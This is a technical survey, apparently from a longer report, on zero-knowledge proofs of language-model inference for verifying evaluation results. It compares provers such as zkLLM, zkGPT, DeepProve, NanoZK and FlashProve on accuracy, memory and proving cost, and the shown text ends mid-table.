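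With a small prime p, a prover could also defeat this check by using the same false value exactly p times. The fractions for that value would add up to p/(β + 152), which is zero modulo p, so the false value would vanish from the equation. The 16,384-token proof makes about 700 billion lookups, more than 300 times p, so Solberg splits them into batches of at most 2³⁰ and counts each batch separately.

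Earlier lookup arguments mostly processed values in sequence, which is inefficient on graphics processors. Sun and colleagues designed tlookup, a lookup argument that applies the same equation to whole arrays at once. The time and memory it needs grow in proportion to the number of values.

Tables can still become too large. An activation function often has to scale down its input as well, and an input with 2³² possible values would need a table of 4.3 billion rows. Sun and colleagues have the prover split the input into a quotient and a remainder. The prover then looks up the function's output for the quotient in one table of 65,536 rows, and uses another of the same size to show that the remainder is in range.

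In Qu and colleagues' system, the prover supplies the result of each division or square root and the proof only checks it, so no table of results is needed. To confirm that the square root of 50 rounds down to 7, the proof only has to show that 7² ≤ 50 < 8². Each such check reduces to showing that a number lies in an allowed range, which a lookup can do. Rounding uses the same method, and it happens so often that these range checks became a bottleneck. Qu and colleagues reduced the number of checks by merging two successive rounding steps into one where possible.

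### Attention

Softmax can't use a single lookup table, because each output depends on every score in the row. For a row of 1,000 scores, the table would need an entry for every possible combination of 1,000 numbers. Sun and colleagues' method, zkAttn, reduces the problem to exponentials of single numbers.

For a row with two scores, 2 and 1, softmax gives e²/(e² + e¹) = 0.73 and e¹/(e² + e¹) = 0.27. The prover can avoid the division by subtracting ln(e² + e¹) = 2.31 from both scores before exponentiating, which gives e^(−0.31) = 0.73 and e^(−1.31) = 0.27. The prover computes 2.31 outside the proof. The proof checks it indirectly, by checking that the outputs add up to 1, which they would not if the number were wrong.

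zkAttn handles exponentials by splitting each input into digits. Since e^(−1.31) = e^(−1) × e^(−0.3) × e^(−0.01), three tables of ten rows can replace one table of 1,000. Sun and colleagues used five tables of 65,536 rows each; a single table would have needed 2⁸⁰. The three lowest digits change the result so little that the prover treats their exponentials as 1 and only checks that the digits are in range.

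Because of rounding, the outputs rarely add up to exactly 1, so zkAttn accepts a small deviation. The total error is about 1 percent, which Sun and colleagues compare to the rounding error of ordinary 16-bit arithmetic. This tolerance also lets more than one output pass verification for the same scores. Under greedy decoding, a tiny difference can determine which of two candidate tokens is selected, and a dishonest developer might use the tolerance to control that choice.

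Solberg's version allows only one output. The prover subtracts the largest score in the row from every score, and proves that the subtracted number is one of the scores and that none exceeds it. The prover then looks up the exponentials in a table with 2²³ inputs, adds them up, and divides each by the total using a table of reciprocals. This stricter version is safer for an evaluation whose result could trigger a halt in training, because it leaves the developer no choice in the arithmetic.

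### Keeping floating-point numbers

Some researchers have tried to prove the floating-point computation directly, so that the developer doesn't need an integer version of the model. The standard method turns every operation into a circuit that works on single bits. Garg, Jain and colleagues noted in *Succinct Zero Knowledge for Floating Point Computations* that this makes proving very slow, because the extra work grows as a power of the number of bits.

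*Zero-Knowledge AI Inference with High Precision* (Riasi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents ZIP, a system that proves activation functions in 64-bit floating point with less computation than earlier methods. ZIP approximates each function with several short polynomials, one for each interval of inputs, and stores their coefficients in a small public table. GeLU, a common activation function, needs only 70 table entries. The model continues with the exact floating-point result, and the prover shows that the relative error between this result and the polynomial's value is below a fixed bound.

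An ordinary lookup argument proves only that each coefficient is in the table, so a cheating prover could combine coefficients from several polynomials or take the two ends of an interval from different rows. ZIP adds constraints that force the prover to use one complete polynomial, with its coefficients in the right order, on the interval that contains the secret input.

ZIP needs a few thousand constraints per activation, up to a thousand times fewer than earlier methods at the same precision. Riasi and colleagues acknowledge that proving still takes longer than with integers. They tested ZIP on standard datasets such as MNIST, which contains handwritten digits. Large language models would be much harder. Qwen2.5-32B computes about 1.8 million activation functions per token. At 2,000 constraints each, this step alone needs about 3.5 billion constraints per token, while Solberg's integer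 version makes about 43 million lookups per token for the entire model. ZIP also shows only that a result is close to the polynomial's value, so several floating-point results could pass.

### What the model loses when it becomes integers

Quantisation replaces each number x in the model with an integer q, using the formula x = S(q − z). S is a scale that many numbers share, and z is the integer that stands for zero. With S = 0.02 and z = 0, a weight of 0.731 becomes 37, which stands for 0.74. Products need a new scale, so each one is multiplied by a fraction and rounded again. Using fewer bits makes proofs faster, but each rounding step moves the model further from the original.

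Most measurements use perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts a text (lower is better), or count how often the integer model's most probable token differs from the original's:

| Source | Model | Number format | Measured change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | LLaMA-2-13B | steps of 2⁻¹⁶ | perplexity rises from 6.520 to 6.528 |
| Solberg | Qwen2.5-32B | 8-bit weights and matrix inputs | perplexity rises by 8.3%; top token differs at 13.7% of positions |
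| Solberg, on FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 4-bit release of the weights | top token differs at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions on two sets of texts |

With 16-bit precision, the loss of accuracy is negligible. *NanoZK* (2026), which uses 16-bit tables for softmax, normalisation and activation functions, reports no measurable change in perplexity. In a small model with 12 layers, the error grew less than threefold from the first layer to the last. The faster provers for larger models use fewer bits and lose more accuracy. In Qwen2.5-32B, about a third of the loss comes from storing the queries and keys, two of the inputs to attention, in 8 bits.

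Some of this loss is avoidable. In two newer Qwen3 models, Solberg divided the available precision between queries and keys more carefully, setting the split separately for each group of attention heads. This removed 53 percent of the perplexity gap in one model and 23 percent in the other, without adding any computation to the proof.

A different top token doesn't always mean a different score. If the two versions of Qwen2.5-32B disagreed independently at 13.7 percent of positions, only 23 percent of ten-token answers would be identical, and long answers would almost never match. But many of the mismatched answers would differ only in wording. Both Qwen3 models scored within 1.6 percentage points of their original versions on MMLU and within 1.7 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that usually take several steps to solve. According to Solberg, FlashProve's developers ran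 no such benchmarks, so its effect on scores is unknown.

If a treaty set a threshold of 60 percent, a model that scores 61 percent in normal use might lose 1.7 points in its integer version and fall below the threshold, and the proof of the lower score would still be valid. The parties could set the threshold a few points lower to allow for this, but they would first need to know how large the loss can be on tests of dangerous capabilities, which published figures for general knowledge and school mathematics don't show.

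A dishonest developer could also make the loss larger than necessary. Solberg's proof covers only the integer model. Anyone can check the conversion by repeating it if the weights are public, but if they are secret, an inspector would need other evidence that the integer version is a fair copy, such as a comparison of the two versions' answers to public questions. The simplest solution is for the developer to use the integer model in its products as well, so there is only one model to test.

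The integer model can also fail to produce an answer. Some of Solberg's number formats have fixed ranges, which the conversion program sets by running about 1,000 tokens of sample text and every vocabulary token in the first position. If an unusual prompt pushes a value outside its range, the model has no defined output and an honest prover has to stop. The rules for missing answers therefore have to cover honest failures as well as refusals.

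### Fitting the trace into memory

The 600 billion committed values in the 16,384-token proof take up 2.4 terabytes at four bytes each, and the prover needs more memory for working data. The weights take up only about 33 gigabytes at one byte each. Memory use therefore grows with the length of the text, and the attention part of the trace grows with the square of the length.

The random numbers for the lookups depend on the commitments to the entire trace, because a prover who knew the numbers earlier could choose false values to fit them. The prover needs the values from every layer again once these numbers are available, so it can't simply delete each part of the trace after committing to it.

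Solberg solves this by computing the trace more than once. The prover first runs the model forwards one layer at a time, commits to each layer's trace, and keeps only the activations that entered the layer. These come to about 27 gigabytes for all 64 layers at 16,384 tokens. After the random numbers are fixed, the prover works backwards from the last layer, recomputing each layer's trace from the stored activations and proving that layer. It computes each layer a third time for the final openings. This limits peak memory on the graphics processor to 72 gibibytes (about 77 gigabytes), which fits on a single device.

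Another method is to prove each segment of the computation separately and then merge the proofs. Wang does this for a version of DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model, and splits even single matrices into small pieces. To show that the output of one step is the input of the next, the proofs for both steps compute the same random combination of the values, and the results must match. The prover then combines the proofs in pairs, with each new proof showing that the two it combines are valid, until one short proof covers the whole run. Yang and colleagues likewise divide inference into reusable operations, each with its own proof method.

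Many machines can generate separate proofs at once, and none needs to hold much of the trace. However, merging the proofs takes extra computation, because each merged proof has to cover all the steps of checking two others. Recomputing avoids this merging but keeps the work in a fixed order. A developer with thousands of transcripts may not need to split any of them, since it can give each machine whole transcripts as long as one layer's trace fits in memory.

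### A formula for the cost

The time to prove one text is the sum of four terms:

time ≈ a·N·T + b·L·H·T²/2 + c·Q·T + d·W

- **a·N·T** is the time to run the integer model, where N is the number of active parameters and T is the number of tokens.
- **b·L·H·T²/2** is for attention, where L is the number of layers and H is the number of attention heads per layer. In each head, every token has a score for itself and for each earlier token, which makes about T²/2 scores.
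- **c·Q·T** is for lookups outside attention and for committing to their results, where Q is the number of these lookups per token.
- **d·W** is for mixing the weights and opening their commitment, where W is the number of weights that the proof uses. It does not depend on the length of the text.

The coefficients a, b, c and d depend on the prover and the hardware. The one-time commitment to the weights comes on top.

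Running the model takes a small part of the total time. Solberg's prover needs about 42 milliseconds to compute one layer's trace for 4,096 tokens, so computing all 64 layers three times takes about 8 of the 92.5 seconds. This also explains why proving time grows more slowly than model size. In Sun and colleagues' tests, proving time rose about tenfold from a model with 125 million parameters to one with 13 billion, about 100 times as many.

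For long texts, attention needs more lookups than any other part of the model. Qwen2.5-32B has 64 layers with 40 heads each, which makes about 344 billion attention scores for 16,384 tokens. Each score needs one lookup, so attention accounts for about half of the 700 billion lookups in that proof. The rest come to about 22 million per token. By the same count, a 4,096-token text needs about 111 billion lookups, a fifth of them for attention.

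The three proving times for Qwen2.5-32B can be used to test the formula, assuming that every lookup takes the same time and that this includes the time spent running the model. One text of 4,096 tokens took 92.5 seconds to prove, and four such texts in one proof took 253 seconds. The additional 332 billion lookups therefore took 160.5 seconds, or about 0.48 seconds per billion. At that rate, about 39 seconds of each proof do not depend on the amount of text and are probably spent mostly on the weights. The predicted time for a single text of 16,384 tokens is then 378 seconds. The measured time was 398 seconds, so the estimate is 5 percent too low.

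Three measurements on one model are weak evidence, and the numbers apply only to a prover that does not hide the weights. But the fixed 39 seconds matter for evaluations with short questions. By this estimate, a separate proof for a 300-token question would take about 42 seconds, and only 3 of those seconds would depend on the question. A developer could save most of that time by putting many questions into each proof.

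## Choosing a prover for models of up to 13 billion parameters

The coefficients in the cost formula differ widely between provers, so a developer has to get them from measurements. Researchers have published many measurements for models of up to 13 billion parameters, but the headline figures refer to different things. One covers a whole model processing 2,048 tokens, another covers a single layer, and a third is a projection for untested hardware.

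### From image classifiers to language models

Early provers for neural networks mostly handled images. zkCNN (Liu, Xie and Zhang, 2021) adapted sum-check to convolutions, the main operation in many image classifiers. According to Sun and colleagues, it proved networks the size of VGG16, a standard classifier, in under two minutes. In *zkComposer* (2026), Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues ran zkCNN on a machine with 192 processor cores, where proving VGG16 took 67 seconds and 9.6 gigabytes of memory.

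Cao, Cosby and colleagues (2023), in *The Cost of Intelligence*, compared zkCNN with five general-purpose proof systems on a common set of small networks. They measured how time and memory grew as the networks became wider and deeper, and ended with a case for a prover built specially for machine learning. (A copy appeared on a cryptography archive in May 2026, so the work can look three years newer than it is.)

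Provers began to handle language models in 2024, when Chen, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues presented ZKML at the EuroSys conference. ZKML translates a model into constraints for a general-purpose proof system. It could produce proofs for GPT-2, a 2019 model whose smallest version has 124 million parameters. When Qu and colleagues ran ZKML on a 16-core server, one proof took 4,026 seconds, or 67 minutes.

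zkLLM came out the same year and handled models about 100 times as large. Its lookup argument and its method for attention both suit graphics processors, and Sun and colleagues ran it on an A100, a data-centre processor with 40 gigabytes of memory. A proof for LLaMA-2-13B on a 2,048-token text took 803 seconds, had a size of 188 kilobytes and took about 4 seconds to check. Committing to the weights took another 986 seconds, once per model. Running the model on that text takes about 53 trillion operations, which the A100 could do in 0.17 seconds at its peak speed. Proving therefore took up to 4,700 times as long as running the model, or perhaps half that ratio at realistic speeds.

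In 2025, Qu and colleagues proved GPT-2 in 21.8 seconds with zkGPT, which they designed for ordinary server processors. Polyhedra built zkPyTorch, which converts models written in PyTorch, the most common framework for neural networks. Polyhedra reported a proving time of 150 seconds per token for Llama-3 8B on a single processor core. Its paper *Data-protective Proofs for Next-Generation AI* describes a later version for Google's Gemma 3 that proves several tokens together, but gives no proving times.

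Several more systems appeared from late 2025 onwards. Wang adapted DeepSeek-V3, which has far more than 13 billion parameters, but timed only separate components. *NanoZK* proves each layer separately. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, or 1,855 with the work spread over several machines. Yang and colleagues claim that OpenLLM's proofs are smaller and take less computation to verify than those of earlier systems, but their abstract contains no figures to compare. zkComposer splits the proofs of zkCNN and zkGPT into parts that can be computed at the same time.

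### The published measurements side by side

The table gives one or two representative results for each system. A dash means there is no comparable figure, and the entries for DeepProve come from its abstract.

| System and model | Hardware | Tokens | Prover time | Memory | Proof size | Verifier time | What the proof covers | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkCNN, VGG16 | 192 cores | one image | 67.0 s | 9.6 GB | 345 KB | 0.002 s | whole network | Sanjaya and colleagues |
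| ZKML, GPT-2 | 16 cores | probably 32 | 4,026 s | – | 7.8 KB | 12.1 s | whole inference | Qu and colleagues |
| zkLLM, OPT-125M | one A100 | 2,048 | 73.9 s | 1.9 GB | 141 KB | 0.34 s | whole inference, but not the choice of token | Sun and colleagues |
| zkLLM, LLaMA-2-13B | one A100 | 2,048 | 803 s | 23.1 GB | 188 KB | 3.95 s | same | Sun and colleagues |
| zkGPT, GPT-2 | 16 cores | apparently 32 | 21.8 s | under 200 GB | 101 KB | 0.35 s | all layers, starting from public embeddings | Qu and colleagues |
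| zkGPT, GPT-2 | 192 cores | 64 | 147.7 s | 240.5 GB | 109 KB | 0.33 s | same | Sanjaya and colleagues |
| zkComposer in 12 parts, GPT-2 | 192 cores | 64 | 30.6 s | 211.1 GB | 269 KB | 0.27 s | same | Sanjaya and colleagues |
| zkPyTorch, Llama-3 8B | one core | – | 150 s per token | – | – | – | – | Polyhedra |
| ZK-DeepSeek, one matrix of DeepSeek-V3 | desktop computer | 24 | 204,138 s | – | 32–36 KB | 0.32 s | one matrix product | Wang |
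| NanoZK, small test model of width 128 | one server processor | – | 94.2 s | under 64 GB | 5.7 KB | 1.7 s | one layer | *NanoZK* |
| DeepProve, GPT-2 | – | – | 0.34 s per token | – | – | 1–3.7 s | whole inference, all generated tokens | Gailly and colleagues |
| DeepProve, Gemma 3 | – | – | 0.70 s per token | – | – | 1–3.7 s | same | Gailly and colleagues |

Gemma 3 comes in five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and Gailly and colleagues do not specify in their abstract which one they proved. DeepProve takes about twice as long per token for Gemma 3 as for GPT-2. In zkLLM's results, proving time grows by half from 125 million to 350 million parameters and triples by 1.3 billion. If DeepProve scales similarly, the model was probably the version with 270 million or 1 billion parameters. This is a guess based on another prover's behaviour, and the 86 tokens per minute is not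 a reliable basis for estimating the proving time of a 12-billion-parameter model.

Wang's longest proof so far covers a single matrix with 3.7 million weights and took 57 hours. About 95 percent of that time went into proofs about the weights, which the developer can reuse for other texts, so proving a second text of the same length would take about two and a half hours. At the same rate, the reusable proofs for all of DeepSeek-V3's weights would take about 1,100 years on the same computer. The proofs ran on a CPU, and Wang expects a GPU version to be several orders of magnitude faster, but even a thousandfold speedup would leave more than a year of work for one machine.

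### How the same prover can look fast or slow

Proving time per token is much lower for longer texts. Qu and colleagues ran zkLLM on GPT-2 and measured 15.8 seconds. If they used the same 32-token input as for their own system, that is 0.49 seconds per token. In Sun and colleagues' tests, OPT-125M, which is almost the same size as GPT-2, took 73.9 seconds for 2,048 tokens, or 0.036 seconds per token. The text was 64 times as long but took less than five times as long to prove, so most of the proving time for the short text did not depend on its length. A developer who scaled the 32-token figure up to a 2,048-token transcript would overestimate the proving time by a factor of almost 14.

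Teams can also differ in what they count as prover time. Qu and colleagues' 21.8 seconds for zkGPT excludes the commitment to the weights, while Sanjaya and colleagues include it in their 147.7 seconds for 64 tokens. Their prover took 3.4 times as long per token, even though their machine had 12 times as many cores. The commitment probably explains some of this gap. Running GPT-2 itself took 0.095 seconds on the same machine, so proving took about 1,560 times as long, but a ratio for a long evaluation run should count the commitment only once.

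Reported speedups over rival systems need the same care. Qu and colleagues report that zkGPT is 279 times faster than the method of Hao and colleagues, but they could not run that method because its code was not public, so they added up times from the original paper. Sun and colleagues report that zkLLM is about 50 times faster than a system they call zkML. That system ran out of memory on models larger than GPT-2, so they estimated its times for those models. This zkML is an earlier prover than the ZKML from EuroSys, built by an overlapping team.

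Comparing provers on different hardware is harder still. In Qu and colleagues' test, zkGPT on a 16-core processor was 38 percent slower than zkLLM on an A100. They argue that zkGPT would probably be faster on equal hardware, because the A100 can do 30 times as many operations per second. But the A100 reaches that speed only when it multiplies matrices of 16-bit numbers. Both provers work with numbers of about 254 bits, so the A100's peak speed is a poor guide to its performance here. The only reliable comparison would be to run both provers on the same machine, but zkGPT has no version for graphics processors.

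### NanoZK and the projection to GPT-2

*NanoZK* compares systems "at GPT-2 scale", but its own figures are for one of GPT-2's 12 layers or part of one, while the other systems' figures are for the whole model. Its table gives 43 and 68 seconds for NanoZK, compared with 21.8 for zkGPT and 15.8 for zkLLM, and a proof size of 6.9 kilobytes, compared with their 101 and 126. For all 12 layers, the paper estimates about 14 minutes and 83 kilobytes.

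That estimate is a projection. GPT-2 has a width of 768, meaning that each token's activations form a list of 768 numbers. The tests on a server processor went up to these widths:

- A complete layer reached a width of 128 and took 94.2 seconds. At 256 it needed more than 64 gigabytes of memory.
- Attention alone reached 256 and took 184.3 seconds.
- The other half of the layer, which contains the activation function, reached 768 and took 6.3 seconds, or 43 seconds including setup.

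The paper projects 25 seconds for attention at a width of 768, on a graphics processor that would do the slowest step 15 to 30 times as fast. This is hard to reconcile with its other numbers. It states that the work grows with the square of the width, so a width of 768 should take nine times as long as 256, or about 1,660 seconds before the speedup. The speedup would reduce that to between 55 and 111 seconds. The projection of 25 seconds holds only if the work grows fourfold instead of ninefold and the full 30-fold speedup applies to every step of the proof. The 68 seconds for a whole layer appear to be the sum of these 25 projected seconds and the 43 seconds measured on an ordinary processor.

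The assumed speedup comes from another company's software on an A100. In *NanoZK*'s own test, a consumer graphics card was at most 8 times as fast as one processor thread at this step, and at most about twice as fast as 32 threads.

The 14-minute figure leaves out some of the computation. The appendix gives attention times for a single head and states that time grows in proportion to the number of heads, of which GPT-2 has 12. The figure is 68 seconds per layer multiplied by 12 layers, so it also omits the final step, which scores the vocabulary. The matrix for that step has more than five times as many weights as all the matrices in one layer combined. Verification would also be slow, at a projected 6 minutes on one thread, compared with a third of a second for zkGPT.

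Two tables in the appendix also conflict. One lists 0.479 seconds as the measured proving time for a layer of width 512, but the other reports that attention at that width ran out of memory. The projected time for the same layer is 31 seconds. *NanoZK* labels its projections clearly in most places and warns against mixing figures from its two test machines, so a careful reader can work this out. But a survey that copies one row from the comparison table will present a partly projected time for a single layer as a result for GPT-2.

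A reader can catch most errors of this kind by multiplying the time for one layer by the number of layers. If the result is far above the headline figure, that figure does not cover the whole model.

### Did earlier systems prove a whole answer?

Gailly and colleagues call DeepProve the first system to prove a full answer efficiently from beginning to end. They describe zkGPT as a "proof-of-concept partial implementation for a single token" and say that zkLLM handles only specific components such as softmax. If they are right, the fastest results in the table are for incomplete proofs.

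zkGPT's proof is partial. It starts from embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for the input tokens, and treats them as public. An inspector who receives only the embeddings can't tell which tokens they stand for without the model's embedding table, which is part of the secret weights. Qu and colleagues time four matrix products in each layer but don't list the final product, which scores the vocabulary. GPT-2 uses the embedding table for that product too. The matrices in the timed products have about 85 million weights across all layers, and the embedding table has most of the remaining 39 million.

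Qu and colleagues' basic protocol also lacks the zero-knowledge property. They write that it "can be incorporated" by adding random masks, a standard technique that usually takes little extra time. A developer who wants to hide a model's weights would have to make sure the masks are included.

zkGPT proves a forward pass over all 32 positions, so describing its cost as "for a single token" is accurate but misleading. Nearly the same work on a finished transcript would support a check of every token in the answer, but zkGPT does not include that check.

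Sun and colleagues' main results for zkLLM are for the entire inference, contrary to the criticism of the paper, though they also report a separate experiment on attention alone. Their protocol works back from the model's output to the prompt and the committed weights, and covers matrix products, attention, activation functions and normalisation. It does not prove that the chosen token had the highest score, so it too does not prove a whole answer, but that missing step is small compared with the rest.

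The code repository for *DeepProve* lists GPT-2, Gemma 3 and Llama 2 as working models. It describes proofs that run from the token embeddings to the choice of the most probable next token, so they cover greedy decoding. DeepProve also handles all generated tokens together.

Gailly and colleagues claim that DeepProve is 20 to 60 times faster than earlier systems, but much of that gap may come from how tokens are counted. At 174 tokens per minute, DeepProve takes 0.34 seconds per token, which is 63 times faster than zkGPT's 21.8 seconds for one new token but only twice as fast as zkGPT's 0.68 seconds per position. zkLLM's result for OPT-125M works out to about 1,660 positions per minute on a single A100, almost ten times DeepProve's ordinary speed and close to the 1,855 that DeepProve reaches with several machines. This does not show that zkLLM is faster, because the hardware and text lengths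 may differ a great deal. But DeepProve's advantage over earlier work is clearer in what it proves than in its speed.

### Why more processor cores bring little

A proof for a large model can occupy one machine for many minutes, and sum-check makes it difficult to shorten that time by adding cores. Each round needs the random challenge from the previous round, so threads can share the additions within a round but must all finish before the next one starts. Taking the challenges from a hash does not remove this dependency, because the hash depends on the prover's previous message.

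Qu and colleagues found that their threads were idle much of the time because each step of the circuit was too small to divide among them. The prover supplies the result of every rounding step as an input, so the checks on different layers of the model do not depend on each other. The researchers therefore rearranged zkGPT's circuit to combine these checks into a few very wide steps, which reduced the total time from 36.5 to 21.8 seconds on 16 cores.

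The wide circuit has to hold data from all layers at once, which uses a lot of memory. Sanjaya and colleagues measured a peak of 240.5 gigabytes for 64 tokens of GPT-2. zkLLM works through the layers in order and needed 1.9 gigabytes for 2,048 tokens of a model of the same size. With so much data in use, zkGPT's threads spend their time waiting for main memory, and adding more of them no longer helps:

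| Cores | zkGPT | Cores × time | zkComposer, 12 parts | Cores × time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 160.5 s | 43 core-minutes | 55.9 s | 15 core-minutes |
| 32 | 146.9 s | 78 core-minutes | 41.7 s | 22 core-minutes |
| 64 | 141.1 s | 151 core-minutes | 33.4 s | 36 core-minutes |
| 128 | 142.9 s | 305 core-minutes | 30.6 s | 65 core-minutes |
| 192 | 147.7 s | 473 core-minutes | 30.6 s | 98 core-minutes |

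Going from 16 to 192 cores makes zkGPT 8 percent faster and ties up 11 times as much processor time. *NanoZK* reports a similar limit. It proves each layer independently, but proving all the layers at once made the prover only 2.66 times as fast, because the threads competed for the same cache, the small fast memory on the processor.

Sanjaya and colleagues cut the model into groups of layers and prove each group separately. The prover first runs the model and commits to the activations at every boundary between groups. Neighbouring proofs use the same commitment at their shared boundary, so the output of one group has to be the input of the next. Random masks hide the activations, with enough randomness to cover every opening. Once the commitments exist, the prover can work on all the groups at the same time. The extra commitments add about 1 to 3 percent to the computation, and the verifier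 checks every group's proof instead of one merged proof.

With 12 parts, one for each layer of GPT-2, the 64-token proof took 30.6 seconds instead of 147.7. Also splitting the text helped only with longer inputs. For 256 tokens, dividing each layer's work into four pieces reduced the time from 100.4 to 88.5 seconds, but the proof grew from 336 kilobytes to 2.1 megabytes and verification time rose from 0.35 to 2.9 seconds. For 64 tokens, even two pieces per layer made the prover slower.

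An evaluation run has thousands of transcripts, and each can be proved independently. The developer therefore cares more about how many proofs a machine completes in a day than how soon any one proof is finished. By that measure, the configuration with the fewest cores is the best in the table, at 15 core-minutes per proof compared with 98 on the full machine. A 192-core machine could make only three such proofs at once, because each needs more than 200 gigabytes of memory, although it would have enough cores for 12.

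zkComposer can also make the 12 parts one after another, which reduces the peak from 240.5 to 31.9 gigabytes for 64 tokens, and from 532.4 to 66 for 256 tokens. The proofs then take 1.4 to 2.1 times as long as with zkGPT. Sanjaya and colleagues expect this to pay off on graphics processors, where a part would fit into the device's own fast memory, but they have not tested it. (Splitting does not always save memory. For the image classifiers, which they ran with all parts at once, it roughly doubled or tripled the peak because each part kept its own copy of some prepared data.)

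DeepProve's distributed version spreads proving across machines, each with its own memory. If it ran GPT-2, its 1,855 tokens per minute is about 11 times the ordinary version's speed on that model. Without knowing the number of machines, we can't tell whether distributing the work increased or reduced the processor time per proof.

### Matching the prover to the claim

Several governments may want to check the same proof, and some fast methods don't allow this. Qu and colleagues also tested an interactive prover by Lu and colleagues, which took 112.3 seconds for GPT-2 and exchanged 2.24 gigabytes of data with the verifier. An interactive proof convinces only the verifier that takes part in it, and this type of protocol has no non-interactive version. Sun and colleagues also describe zkLLM as interactive, and assume that the verifier reports the outcome honestly, which a rival state might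 not do. However, zkLLM's random challenges could come from a hash instead of the verifier, so that each government could check the proof itself.

For a model with 7 or 13 billion parameters and secret weights, zkLLM has the most complete measurements, including memory and the time to commit. A developer would have to add the hashing step and the check on each chosen token to it. DeepProve already has the token check, and its support for Llama 2 suggests that it can handle models of this size. However, its published speeds are for GPT-2 and Gemma 3. zkGPT and zkComposer are useful mainly for testing methods on small models. Provers built for larger models may also be the better choice below 13 billion parameters. FlashProve took 58.8 seconds for a 1,024-token prompt, or 0.06 seconds per token, compared with 0.39 for zkLLM's largest model, although FlashProve ran on a newer graphics processor.

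The developer can run each candidate prover on its own model with two texts of different lengths, such as 500 and 2,000 tokens, and time the weight commitment separately. Comparing the two runs shows how much of the proving time is fixed and how much additional tokens add. The longer run also shows whether the trace fits in memory.

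## Proving inference on models of 31 to 400 billion parameters

Two systems from 2026 prove inference on models well above 13 billion parameters while keeping the weights secret. Attestable, a start-up, reported results for a 31-billion-parameter model in August. In November, Anthropic released FlashProve and tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. Anthropic published the code and a technical report, so outsiders know far more about FlashProve than about Attestable's prover.

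Only one earlier system, the open-source VerInf, had produced a proof for Maverick, according to *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026). VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove a forward pass over 1,000 tokens. It ran on a DGX Spark, a desktop machine, according to *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (孙, 2026), a Chinese account of the technical report. The proof was 93.6 gigabytes and took 17.7 hours to check on 20 processor cores. FlashProve needs about a minute for a text of similar length, and its proof is 5,000 times smaller. It ran on an H100, which is much faster than a DGX Spark, and this explains part of the difference in time but not the difference in proof size. The two systems also prove somewhat different statements.

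### Committing, proving and checking

Anthropic built FlashProve with researchers from two universities, EPFL and MIT, and from the cryptography company StarkWare. The system works in three stages:

1. The developer encodes the weights and computes a commitment to them. For Maverick this takes about 39 minutes and leaves 2.15 gigabytes of files, which the developer keeps for later proofs.
2. The developer answers requests at normal speed and stores the transcripts. Separate hardware later reruns the model on each transcript, records the trace and makes a proof of about 18.78 megabytes for a 1,024-token request.
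3. The inspector downloads the commitment and its supporting proofs once, about 6.5 megabytes in total, and then one proof per request. Checking a proof takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one, and needs no graphics processor.

Pogorelec reports that one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. The limit probably comes from the zero-knowledge property. Each proof opens the encoded weights at some positions, and the randomness that hides the weights can cover only a limited number of openings. An evaluation run of a few thousand prompts is far below this limit. But a developer who also proved a million customer requests a day would need a new commitment after about 16 days, and would then have to convince inspectors that the weights had not changed.

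Proving some customer requests would also be useful. Constantin notes that independent evaluators could use FlashProve to confirm that the model they test is the one customers get. Under a treaty, this would make it harder to submit a deliberately weakened model, because the developer would have to sell that model too.

*FlashProve-Next*, a design for commercial services, removes the limit on requests by using fresh randomness in each proof to hide every value that depends on the weights. But it has to store the encoded weights, which take 32 to 64 bytes per parameter. For a model of Maverick's size, that is 12.8 to 25.6 terabytes.

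Checking a proof takes little hardware, but it isn't fast. Using 24 threads instead of one saves only 4 seconds, so an inspector with a 24-core machine can check more proofs by giving each one its own core than by using all the cores on one proof at a time. If the checks don't slow each other down, the machine finishes one about every 0.9 seconds. The proof is useful because the inspector doesn't have the model's weights. An inspector who had them would do better to rerun Maverick on the same 1,024 tokens, which takes only about 0.13 seconds of H100 time.

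FlashProve's proofs are also about 100 times larger than zkLLM's proof for LLaMA-2-13B, even though they cover half as many tokens. zkLLM relies on elliptic curves, which allow very short proofs but could be broken by a large quantum computer. FlashProve relies on hash functions, and *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that Anthropic expects it to withstand such computers. That protection seems worth 19 megabytes per request for an agreement meant to last decades.

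### Fitting 400 billion parameters on one graphics processor

In Anthropic's tests, Maverick's weights took up about 232 gigabytes, nearly three times the memory of an 80-gigabyte H100. FlashProve keeps the weights in the host machine's ordinary memory, where it needs about 290 gigabytes, and copies them to the graphics processor in segments of about one layer each. Maverick has 48 layers, according to Vultr's *Llama 4 Maverick 17B 128E*, so an average layer takes up just under 5 gigabytes. This leaves most of the graphics processor's memory free for the trace, which FlashProve also splits into segments.

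The trace is much smaller than the total parameter count would suggest. Each mixture-of-experts layer in Maverick contains 128 alternative blocks, called experts, and one more that every token uses. A small network called the router scores the 128 experts for each token and sends the token to the highest-scoring one. FlashProve records only the experts that ran, so the size of the trace depends on the 17 billion active parameters.

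The proof must also show that the router picked the right expert. Otherwise a developer who wanted a low score could send tokens to unsuitable experts, and every matrix product would still match the committed weights.

FlashProve hides the model's weights, activations and router choices from the inspector, but the inspector learns the model's architecture. The router's choices depend on its secret weights, so an outsider who saw enough choices could begin to reconstruct the router.

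A mixture-of-experts design reduces the prover's work on the weights less than its work on the trace. Pogorelec's statement that the prover touches only the active parameters is true only for a single token, because different tokens can use different experts. If the router spread 1,024 tokens at random over 128 experts, each expert would have about a 1 in 3,000 chance of receiving none. Real routers spread tokens less evenly, but a full request probably still uses most of Maverick's 400 billion parameters. In that case, the prover has to load most of the weights and check them against the commitment even for a single request.

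### Proving requests in batches

FlashProve can share some of this work among up to 64 requests. Requests in a batch use the same queries to the weight commitment, and the graphics processor works on parts of their proofs in parallel. The figures below, from Razzaq's and 孙's accounts, are for one H100 with 24 processor cores. Dividing the number of tokens by the speed gives the time for the batch of 64.

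| Requests in the batch | Time for the batch | Time per request | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.8 s | 58.8 s | 17.4 |
| 24 | 223 s | 9.3 s | 110 |
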